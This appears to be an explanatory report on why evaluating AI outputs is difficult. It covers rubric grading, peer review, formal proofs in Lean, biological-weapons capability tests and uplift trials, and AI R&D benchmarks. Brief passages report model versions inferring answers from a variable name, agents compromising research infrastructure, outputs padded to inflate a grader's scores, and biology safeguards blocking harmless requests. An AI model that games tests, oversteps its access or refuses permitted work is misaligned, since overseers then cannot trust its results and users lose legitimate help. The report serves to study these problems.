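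Agreement among the model graders depended more clearly on the question they were asked. The models also checked plans against rubrics, and their kappas were between 0.57 and 0.63 on whether a plan covers everything a criterion asks for, but below 0.35 on whether it justifies its choices well or overlooks a flaw. The same models graded the same plans on both kinds of question, so the cognitive level of the work can't explain the difference. Coverage is easier to check because a grader can point to the passage that deals with the criterion, while a flaw that the plan never mentions has no such passage.

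These figures only compare models with each other. When experts marked a criterion as satisfied, the model graders agreed 22% to 49% of the time. The experts tended to pass a criterion even if the plan addressed it imperfectly, while the models were told to fail it if the plan violated any of seven general guidelines.

Weak checks also cause problems when developers train models on them. A copy of the original model graded the plans during training, and its scores rose throughout. After about 120 training steps, a stronger grader's scores no longer kept pace. The later plans contained superfluous details, which may have inflated the weaker grader's scores.

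Models wrote their worst plans in mathematics, where GPT-5 satisfied 37% of the criteria, compared with 49% to 55% in seven other subjects. Mathematicians can check proofs more rigorously than researchers in most fields can check results, but a plan for finding a proof is still prose that somebody has to judge.

### Research ideas and finished papers

A shorter product gives graders even less to check. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked language technology researchers to review project ideas, some by experts and some by a language model. To measure agreement, they split each idea's reviewers into two groups, used one group's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and counted how often the other group put an idea on the same side. The groups agreed 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

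By the same measure, reviewers of papers submitted to two large machine-learning conferences agreed 66% of the time at NeurIPS in 2021 and 72% of the time at ICLR in 2024. A paper reports experiments, so a reviewer can see whether the idea worked. Conference reviewers can also revise their scores after reading each other's reviews, which may explain part of the difference.

An idea can look better or worse once somebody has tried it. In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out an idea, and other experts reviewed the results. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas. Reviewers who saw only the ideas could therefore have agreed perfectly and still ranked them wrongly.

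NeurIPS has twice measured how consistent its decisions are. In 2014, two separate committees reviewed the same 166 papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that both accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101 and they split on 43. The committees agreed on 74% of the papers, but because both rejected most papers, they would have agreed on 61% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.33. About half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other.

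In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023), Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment on 882 papers from the 2021 conference. The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and about half of the accepted list would again have changed if the review had been rerun. Kappa was about 0.34, nearly the same as for the HealthBench doctors, who each spent far less effort on a single criterion. This is poor agreement for such a laborious procedure, in which each committee pools several reviews and discusses them.

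Many of these papers were probably near the borderline, where small differences of opinion decide the outcome. But Cortes and Lawrence also found that reviewers' scores for accepted papers didn't correlate with how often researchers later cited them. This may be partly because accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Citations are a rough measure of importance, but they are one of the few that don't depend on the reviewers' judgement.

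### Stories, messages and jokes

Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2024), in *Art or Artifice?*, had creative-writing experts judge 48 short stories with 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ending feels natural and earned. Twelve stories came from the New Yorker, and three language models wrote the rest from summaries of the same plots. Three experts read each story. Agreement between them averaged a kappa of 0.41, slightly higher than among the conference committees.

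Much of this agreement probably reflects the large gap in quality between the professional stories, which passed about 85% of the tests, and the models' stories, which passed between 9% and 30%. Even if experts had agreed only on those differences between writers and otherwise judged each story independently, kappa would have been roughly 0.3. Experts comparing stories of similar quality would probably agree less.

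Language models used as graders on the same tests did much worse, and none of their verdicts correlated positively with the experts'. Those models date from 2023. In 2025, *LitBench* found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the story that readers preferred in 73% of pairs. Those preferences came from pooled Reddit votes, which are easier to predict than one expert's opinion because individual tastes partly cancel out.

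In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had the same kind of people grade three products. Participants worked with a chatbot to recreate a target picture, write a message applying for a sales job, and turn sets of letters into funny acronyms ("CRTW" became "Cats Request Tuna Weekends"). Three people rated 54 submissions for each task, and GPT-5 rated them with the same rubrics. The first two columns of the table show the published correlations.

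| Task | Two people | GPT-5 and the average of three people | GPT-5 and one person (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreate a picture | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Job application message | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Funny acronyms | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Averaged over the tasks, the published correlations are almost equal, at 0.30, and Morabito and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But an average of three ratings is less noisy than one rating, so GPT-5 had an easier target. The last column adjusts for this:

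correlation with one person = correlation with the average × √((1 + 2r) / 3)

Here r is the correlation between two people's ratings. After the adjustment, GPT-5 agreed with a person slightly more than two people agreed with each other on the pictures, but only about half as much on the messages and acronyms.

Both people and GPT-5 agreed best on the task with an external target, as the checkability explanation predicts. With 54 submissions, each of GPT-5's correlations has a standard error of about 0.14, so its higher correlation on pictures is probably real, but the small difference between messages and acronyms could easily be chance. The tasks also differ somewhat in cognitive level, because matching a given picture takes less invention than making up a joke.

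Even a joke has a part that anyone can check. A program could confirm that "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" has the right initials, and the rubric scored this separately from amusement and novelty, which depend on the reader.

### What a proof checker settles

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an internal model solved or made progress on 372 open mathematics problems. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% came with code for Lean, the proof checker most popular among mathematicians.

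*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person or a model writes the definitions, the theorem and its proof in Lean's language. Lean's kernel, the part of the program that checks proofs, then tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones, and Lean rejects the proof if any step fails.

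Two people who run the same code get the same verdict. This consistency is valuable because Lean's kernel accepts only steps that the rules allow; a program that accepted everything would be consistent too, but useless. Lean has had a bug that weakened the kernel's guarantee, but programmers can find and fix such a bug, whereas two critics may never agree on whether a story's ending is earned.

Hales's own work shows that a proof can become checkable without any change in how creative an achievement it was. In 1998 he proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, with the help of long computer calculations. After years of work, a panel of referees reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but couldn't verify all the calculations. Hales and others then wrote a formal version, which took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, and the referees' remaining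 doubt no longer mattered.

Formal versions of proofs have become much easier to produce. Hales reports that in 2026 Anthropic's AI formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines. A program may therefore now be able to check work that only experts could judge a few years ago. But running the check sometimes takes a lot of computing power. Xena describes how a check of the Fermat code ran out of memory on an ordinary machine but succeeded on one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

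Formalising a proof can also reveal mistakes that human readers missed. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, took about a hundred mathematicians several decades. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found an issue in a published argument and had to prove that step another way.

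OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts within a day of releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on its construction. None of the three came with Lean code, as one would expect if a checker prevents such errors. This is weak evidence, though, because all three withdrawals came from one mistake, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so a mistake in a randomly chosen manuscript would more likely than not have been in one without code.

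### What the checker leaves to judgement

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to decide whether that statement says what the mathematician meant. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

For all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as properly written. People would notice the mistake when nobody could prove the statement.

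A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would meet the condition, so the theorem would be trivially true. Lean would then accept a very short proof that does nothing to solve Fermat's problem.

The formal statement can also be correct but weaker than the paper's main theorem. According to Xena, 290 OpenAI theorems come with Lean code, and for around 38 of them (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a 1960 problem in algebra, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code always covered the main result, so a reader who sees "checked in Lean" has to check which statement the code proves.

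A Lean expert can usually compare a short formal statement with the original quickly, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and according to Xena, nobody is known to have carefully checked all those for the exceptional groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the AI system proved it. A wrong definition would probably have left a group out of the catalogue or added one that doesn't exist, making the theorem false.

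On October 10, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that mathematicians still hadn't checked this systematically, but saw no reason to expect failures. The checking is slow but doesn't depend on taste, since two experts who disagree about whether zero belongs in a statement can look up what the original problem says.

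A result's importance is harder to settle. Leech and colleagues judge that at least three of the proofs are of the highest theoretical interest, comparable to work that wins a Fields Medal, one of the top prizes in mathematics. They also count 90 of the 500 most important open problems as solved, but AI models produced that ranking. In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), a mathematician says that a human would have won "an instant Fields Medal".

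Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but he considers this a poor reason to dismiss them because mathematical ideas often prove useful later. Someone who cares mainly about applications could accept every proof and still rank the results differently, and checking the proofs further would not resolve that disagreement.

Originality is just as hard to grade. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer calls the solutions to two of the problems "deeply creative". Both use a technique that Sauer had developed, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. Sauer found the solutions creative partly because the two problems are so different, but a stricter grader could call the same use of his technique skilful borrowing.

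A proof also has to be readable for people to learn from it. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises better citations, explanations and presentation in future releases, none of which Lean checks. Lean also doesn't check whether a library of formal mathematics will be useful to others. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

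### Does checkability explain the disagreement?

The case for checkability is strongest when a table separates checkability from cognitive level. The two examples of lower-level questions come from the rubric discussion and the paracetamol questions.

| | A fixed rule decides | Graders have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Lower levels | Maximum dose of paracetamol: graders with a key hardly differ | Three "notable" signs of a blood disorder: agreement of 0.16 among faculty |
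| Create | Formal proof: the same verdict every time | Conference papers: kappa of about 0.34; stories: 0.41 |

The big difference in agreement is between the columns, rather than from the top row to the bottom, as we would expect if cognitive level were the main cause. The numbers in the right-hand column aren't strictly comparable because they come from different measures, and the blood-disorder figure is based on a single question. But the Kepler proof and the model graders' marks on research plans support the same conclusion, and in both cases the work being graded stayed the same.

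Someone who thinks the difficulty of evaluation depends on cognitive level can reply that Lean, the proof checker, tests only part of the skill. Creating something means making it new and worthwhile as well as correct. People gave OpenAI's model its problems, so it didn't have to recognise which questions were worth asking. On this view, Lean checks the part of the work closest to applying rules, while human graders have to judge the creative part, and they disagree about it as much as they do about stories.

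The reply is right about what a test score means. Proving 100 formal theorems shows that a model can find proofs, but not whether it could choose a fruitful problem or develop a new theory. It is therefore an overstatement to present such a score as a measure of mathematical creativity, even if all graders agree on the score.

However, the reply largely supports the checkability explanation, since it attributes disagreement about originality and importance to the lack of a rule for settling them. Finding a proof that mathematicians have sought for decades also takes much more than applying rules, yet Lean can make such a proof easy to verify without making it easier to find.

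Higher cognitive levels may still involve more that graders can't check. A complete assessment of created work nearly always requires a judgement of originality, which grading a recall question rarely does. Cognitive level would then affect disagreement between graders indirectly, by changing how much of the grade depends on judgement. This would explain why higher levels and greater disagreement so often go together. Test builders could still reduce disagreement by grading only the checkable part, but the test would measure less.

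Researchers could test whether cognitive level has any effect beyond that of checkability. They could ask mathematicians to grade formally verified proofs of two kinds, solutions to textbook exercises and proofs of previously open problems, matched for length and subject. Every grader would rate the same quality, such as how clearly the proof explains why the theorem is true. Correctness would already be settled, and rating clarity would require judgement for both kinds of proof. If graders disagreed more about the proofs of previously open problems, checkability alone couldn't explain it. The exercises would have to be new to the graders, because people may agree about a familiar proof simply by remembering what their textbook said about it.

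## Biological weapons risk: from multiple-choice questions to laboratory trials

Developers cannot let people try to build a biological weapon to find out whether a model would help them, so they run dangerous-capability evaluations made of proxy tasks, which are easier to score and require some of the same skills. The cheapest are multiple-choice questions about biology. More demanding tasks involve troubleshooting or writing long plans. The most expensive evaluations are uplift trials, in which people attempt a task with and without help from a model.

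OpenAI and Anthropic each compare the results with two thresholds. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the whole process without people. Anthropic similarly distinguishes CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons, from CB-2, for novel ones.

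### Multiple-choice questions about knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) mainly tests knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to measure the potential for malicious use and help reduce that potential. According to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), it has about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Answers are marked against a fixed key, so testing another model costs very little.

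Researchers also use WMDP to study unlearning, training a model to lose dangerous knowledge while keeping the rest. A good method lowers the WMDP score and leaves the MMLU score unchanged. But a low WMDP score is reassuring only if the model has to rely on memory, because a model with web search might still look up a fact it has unlearned, much as GPT-4o used search to find answers on SimpleQA.

OpenAI has a harder multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and seldom write down. The test has 60 unpublished questions with four options each. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses 80% as the yardstick, which is the score experts get when their most common answer to each question is taken as their answer. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, lower than the 69% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on what appears to be the same test.

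The newer model did worse because it often declined to answer. Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right, and 48 would have matched the experts. OpenAI also calculates an upper limit by counting refusals and evasive answers as correct, which raises the total to 54, or 90%. Leaving those 16 questions out gives 38 of 44, or 86%. Even with a fixed answer key, whether Astra matches the experts depends on how the developer scores refusals and evasive answers.

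### Protocols and troubleshooting

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, uses practical research tasks, such as finding the fault in a laboratory protocol, rather than factual questions. Its successor, LABBench2, requires open answers and sets the tasks in more realistic contexts, where a model may have to retrieve a paper or open a file. *LABBench2* (2026) reports that leading models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower on it than on the original.

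OpenAI took 108 of the protocol questions in LAB-Bench and removed the answer options. Each question puts a glaring error into a published protocol, describes the failed result and asks how to fix the protocol. OpenAI's own test, TroubleshootingBench, uses the same format with subtler errors. It has three questions for each of 52 protocols that scientists wrote down from their own laboratory work.

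The best-known test at this level is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), by the nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Virologists wrote the questions and reviewed each other's work. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The test-taker must select every true statement and no false one. The 36 virologists who served as the human baseline averaged 22.1%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts their average at 21.1% when the questions that need images are excluded.

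Experts score so low partly because of the all-or-nothing marking. Suppose a question has six statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 78% of the time. The virologist would get all six right about 22% of the time (0.78⁶). A model that is right about each statement 91% of the time would score 57%. On that simple assumption, a model that judges single statements only moderately better than experts can score more than twice their average. An error in the key for one statement would also invalidate the whole question.

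The table shows Astra's results on OpenAI's four tests for the High threshold. The expert yardstick is roughly the score that only one in five experts exceeds, except for tacit knowledge, where it is 80%.

| Test | Questions | Form of answer | Expert yardstick | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT questions) | 322 | Select all true statements | 31% | 56% | 63% |
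| Published protocols | 108 | Short answer | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | One of four options | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | Short answer | 36% | 48% | 63% |

In the two short-answer tests, experts did better on published protocols with glaring errors than on unpublished ones with subtle errors, as one would expect. Astra did worse on the published ones, whether or not refusals are counted. The 18-point gap between the experts' scores on the two tests is uncertain because OpenAI used different experts for each (19 and 12 people).

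By 2025 the leading model outperformed 94% of the virologists on the VCT. Top scores have since stagnated far below 100%, with the leading models bunched together. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports scores of 0.58 for that model, 0.59 for Claude Mythos 5 and 0.55 for Claude Opus 5. With an older version of the testing software, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56, which reverses their order.

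For safety decisions, though, the VCT had largely served its purpose before the scores bunched together. It was meant to show whether a model falls short of experts, so once every leading model scores well above them, another five points hardly matter. A test of whether models have passed a threshold can therefore stop being useful even when the top scores are only half the maximum.

In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, scored higher than any human expert on each of four knowledge tests. But when SecureBio's own scientists worked with the model directly, they still had to make up for its weaknesses in judgement and perspective.

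### Written plans and expert marks

Developers test judgement with longer tasks. Anthropic uses two virology tasks in which a model designs a complex process from beginning to end, and it treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one and 0.87 on the other.

Anthropic also does a form of red teaming in which specialists develop a dangerous scenario with the model's help and then rate the uplift it provided. The scale runs from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that few people in the world could offer. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists gave it a 3, meaning that it is comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it a 0.

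The median of those three chemistry scores is 3 and the mean is 2, so the choice of average matters. Graders apply rubrics differently even when they mark identical answers, and here each expert rated a different conversation. Three ratings are too few to show whether the chemist who gave 0 was stricter, asked worse questions, or met a real weakness that the others missed.

In another exercise, five biologists with PhDs each worked with a specialist in language models for 16 hours. Anthropic chose a beneficial task, protecting a crop from an engineered disease, as a stand-in for a harmful one. Two teams included experts in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell those teams' plans from the other three, and Anthropic concludes that generalists with the model largely overcame their lack of expertise. That may be true, but with five teams and noisy scores, the graders could easily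 have missed a considerable difference.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's mixed results from the version of this exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model released in November 2026. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Yet no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in time without the model, but no team did the same task without it for comparison.

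### Uplift trials on a computer

Unlike these exercises, an uplift trial has a control group. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several leading mid-2025 models with novices who had only the internet. The tasks came from eight tests, including the VCT and LAB-Bench, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

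Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The interval excludes a small effect, but there were few participants. Ten people without a scientific background did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who could program, typically did one coding task each.

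The models often scored higher alone than novices did with the models' help. On such questions, a novice could have done better by copying the model's answers. The trial therefore shows that a model gives novices access to good answers, but it provides less evidence about whether they could act on them.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs help novices do laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that model steps in producing a virus, using a virus that carries genes in research. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally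 block dangerous requests.

Participants received goals and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant, but no instructions. The main outcome was finishing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), against five of 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters and with models more than doubling it.

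Results were better for cell growing, where 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Those who succeeded with models did so about six days earlier on average than those who succeeded without them. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data, and estimated that using AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

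The factor of about 1.4 at the bench is much smaller than the factor of 4 on the computer, although both trials used models of the same generation. One reason may be that the laboratory participants without models could find ordinary procedures online. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Another reason may be that the models often got DNA sequences and supplies wrong when participants had to assemble DNA, and novices can't easily spot such errors.

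The trial also complicates the explanation based on checkable answers. Marking was easy because a machine counted the living cells and a sequencing company read the DNA, so two graders would have had little to disagree about. The hard part was getting people to produce something to mark. Steady pipetting, like visual perception, falls outside the six cognitive levels.

### Why trials cost more and still miss effects

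Participants attended 37 four-hour sessions on average, for a total of about 22,600 participant-hours for one comparison. Hong and colleagues also needed a laboratory with the right safety level, and staff who assessed samples without knowing which group they came from. A question set also needs experts, but only once, because developers can compare every later model with the same baseline. If 12 scientists each spent 20 minutes per question on the 156 questions of TroubleshootingBench, their baseline would take 624 hours.

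In a trial, the model is part of the treatment, so testing a new model requires new participants. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the laboratory trial. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session.

Even this trial was too small, because so few people succeeded. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks. At the success rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group and some 74,000 hours of attendance.

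Smaller trials rarely detect a change in the success rate when success is rare. Suppose each group has ten people, and a model triples the success rate from 5% to 15%. The difference would be statistically significant only if at least four people with the model succeeded and nobody in the other group did. That would happen in about 3% of such trials. Earlier trials often had eight to ten participants in total, according to Zhang and colleagues. Those trials could still detect differences in the quality of written plans, because every participant gets a score.

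### What developers now decide on

In July 2025, ChatGPT Agent became the first product that OpenAI classed as High for biological risk, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, and called the decision precautionary. It gave Astra the same classification in September 2026 for a similar reason. Astra passed three of the four tests in the table, but OpenAI thinks two of them, tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench, may be saturated and is considering retiring both. It also says further laboratory trials might change the conclusion.

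To test for the Critical threshold, OpenAI has moved to unpublished experiments. A model receives some of the laboratory measurements, for instance of how mutations change the activity of a well-studied human protein, and predicts the rest. A program then scores the predictions against the actual measurements. For that protein, the threshold was explaining 60% of the variation, and Astra's predictions explained 40%. Astra also missed the thresholds on three similar tests, so OpenAI did not class it as Critical.

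These tests have answers that nobody can look up and no grader needs to judge. However, the Critical threshold concerns creating something new, and predicting measurements is a proxy for that. OpenAI also had to use judgement to set the thresholds, which it did after internal discussion and, for the three newest tests, a survey of 14 outside experts. It admits that setting those three was difficult.

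Two older tests show that a test can be flawed even when its answers are checkable. In one, models had to identify which of five designed proteins bind to a target, without being given the number that do. Some unfinished versions of Astra inferred that only one did from a variable name in the test software, "single_true". In the other, a separate AI model scored DNA designs, and OpenAI feared that future models would learn to imitate the scoring model's mistakes. OpenAI is retiring both tests.

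Anthropic relies more on people. In June 2026, it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that the model was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Its case that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 rested largely on the model's poor judgement, few new ideas and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company keeps strong biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of the same model, while vetted organisations can apply for access to Mythos.

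Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) names help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one of four areas of severe risk. A later revision, described in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, adds lower "Tracked Capability Levels", which trigger assessment and precautions before a model reaches a critical level. These earlier thresholds make sense when nobody can measure exactly where the critical level lies.

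### The argument from necessary skills

Behind the cheap tests is an argument with two premises:

1. A model can give dangerous help only if it has a certain lower-level skill, such as troubleshooting a protocol.
2. This model lacks that skill.

If dangerous help requires knowledge that a model lacks, the model can't give that help. This is why a few hundred questions were once enough to clear a model. A model that passes the test can no longer be cleared this way, but passing doesn't show that it is dangerous, because a plan may still fail for lack of judgement or manual skill.

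A pass is weaker evidence of danger when more harmless models also pass. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and 98% of dangerous models pass a test. If 30% of harmless models pass too, a pass raises the probability of danger from 10% to 27%, and a failure lowers it to 0.3%. If 95% of harmless models pass, a pass leaves the probability at about 10%, so the test is no longer informative, even though its questions are as good as before.

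The first premise is weaker than it looks because the model doesn't have to do everything alone. Someone with years of laboratory experience may need help only with an idea or an analysis, not with protocols. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward. The model's poor judgement is therefore less of a safeguard when the user has good judgement. Search engines and specialised software can supply other missing skills.

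We can reasonably assume that a person who can't repair a simple protocol can't handle a difficult one, but Astra's results on the two short-answer tests suggest that this assumption isn't reliable for models. SecureBio's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol also suggests this. Astra scored lower on niche biological knowledge (61.6% against 67.6%), but a version of it without trained refusals was better at rebuilding published biological AI tools from their papers, recovering 83% of the tools' performance against 69%. A developer who had cleared Astra because of its lower knowledge score would have missed this improvement.

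OpenAI's decision departs from the strict argument. Astra fell short of the experts on published protocols, which would have ruled out the High level if that test measured a necessary skill. OpenAI classed the model as High anyway, in effect treating the four tests as separate signs of danger instead of required steps. For the Critical level, OpenAI still uses failure on a test to rule the level out, so it matters a great deal there whether the tested skills are necessary. A team that can design proteins with other software might not need a language model to predict their properties.

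### Overstated danger or late decisions

Hong and colleagues are the best source for the view that question sets overstate the risk. Experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. In the trial, participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some respects, since the organisers provided a working laboratory and the materials.

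Excessive caution also blocks legitimate work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 because they stopped too many harmless requests. Work in fields such as virology and toxicology stayed blocked, although much of it is ordinary medical research.

One argument for deciding early is that the evidence is old, since the only large laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant uplift. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, since users will become more skilled and developers will add better tools. Some people are apparently already trying to misuse models, as Anthropic said in September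 2026 that it had blocked misuse that could have supported biological weapons, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026).

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 stays below CB-2 but doubts that Anthropic's method would catch a sudden jump in advance. He asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. This seems the stronger criticism of current practice. The laboratory trial is good evidence that 2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. It doesn't support the CB-2 decisions, which concern experts and new weapons and rest on ratings from small panels. If a panel set the decisive score beforehand, a bad result would at least be harder to explain away.

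Researchers could also get results sooner if they counted completed steps instead of finished projects. Hong and colleagues split four of the laboratory tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps aren't independent, because the same people carried an early lead forward, so this is weaker evidence than 21 separate successes. But many more people complete an early step than produce a virus, so a smaller trial can detect a difference in early steps. The eight-week trial was too short to show whether those who got further would eventually have finished.

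## AI research ability: from scored tasks to staff judgement

Where biological weapons are concerned, developers worry about what a person could do with a model's help, but their worry about AI research is how fast it could move. Models that can do the work of AI researchers could help build better models, which would then do that work better still. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests leading models, notes that some economic models predict that progress that would take many years at the current rate will take only months. However, CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, mentions other observers who see the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

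It is less clear what developers would do if a model passed. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI promises to slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. In July 2026, it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after agents compromised its research infrastructure. When it restricted work on Astra in August, computing for that class of model fell by 59% within a week, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of the fall. Restricting one model may therefore do little to slow a company's research overall.

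### Contests and engineering problems

Kaggle is a website where people compete to train the model that makes the best predictions from a dataset. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) gave 75 past Kaggle contests to AI agents, which are language models with software that lets them run code and use tools. One contest is about how quickly mRNA vaccines degrade. For each contest, the agent receives the description and the data, and has 24 hours to submit a file of predictions. A program scores the file, and the score shows where the agent would have finished among the human teams. In a contest with at least 1,000 teams, the top 10% win a medal.

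The best agent in 2024 combined OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, software built for Kaggle contests, and won a medal in 16.9% of attempts. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, but only 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose alternatives, which tended to end their runs early. A model may therefore score low only because nobody has found the right software for it yet.

More than half of o1-preview's medals were gold, which is odd for an agent that usually won nothing. One likely reason is that agents could use techniques that didn't exist when people entered the contests. o1-preview won at least one medal in 34.1% of contests when given eight attempts at each. If its chance of a medal on each attempt had been 16.9% in every contest, that figure would have been 77%, so it must have failed repeatedly at many contests. Someone using the agent for real work would have to pick out the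 good attempt without seeing the final ranking.

Solutions to these contests are often on the public web. Chan and colleagues disqualified code that was more than 60% similar to any of the top 50 public solutions, but this check can't detect new code based on a memorized winning idea. By October 2025, a newer system described in *The FM Agent* (2025) had outperformed all the earlier systems in the paper's comparison on every measure.

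RE-Bench, which METR built, puts people and agents in the same conditions. Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *RE-Bench*, set seven engineering problems, such as speeding up a piece of code for graphics chips or repairing a corrupted model. Each comes with a working but mediocre solution, powerful chips and a way to score progress. The score is:

normalised score = (final result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

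If the starting model answers 40% of questions correctly and the reference solution reaches 60%, an agent that gets to 50% scores 0.5.

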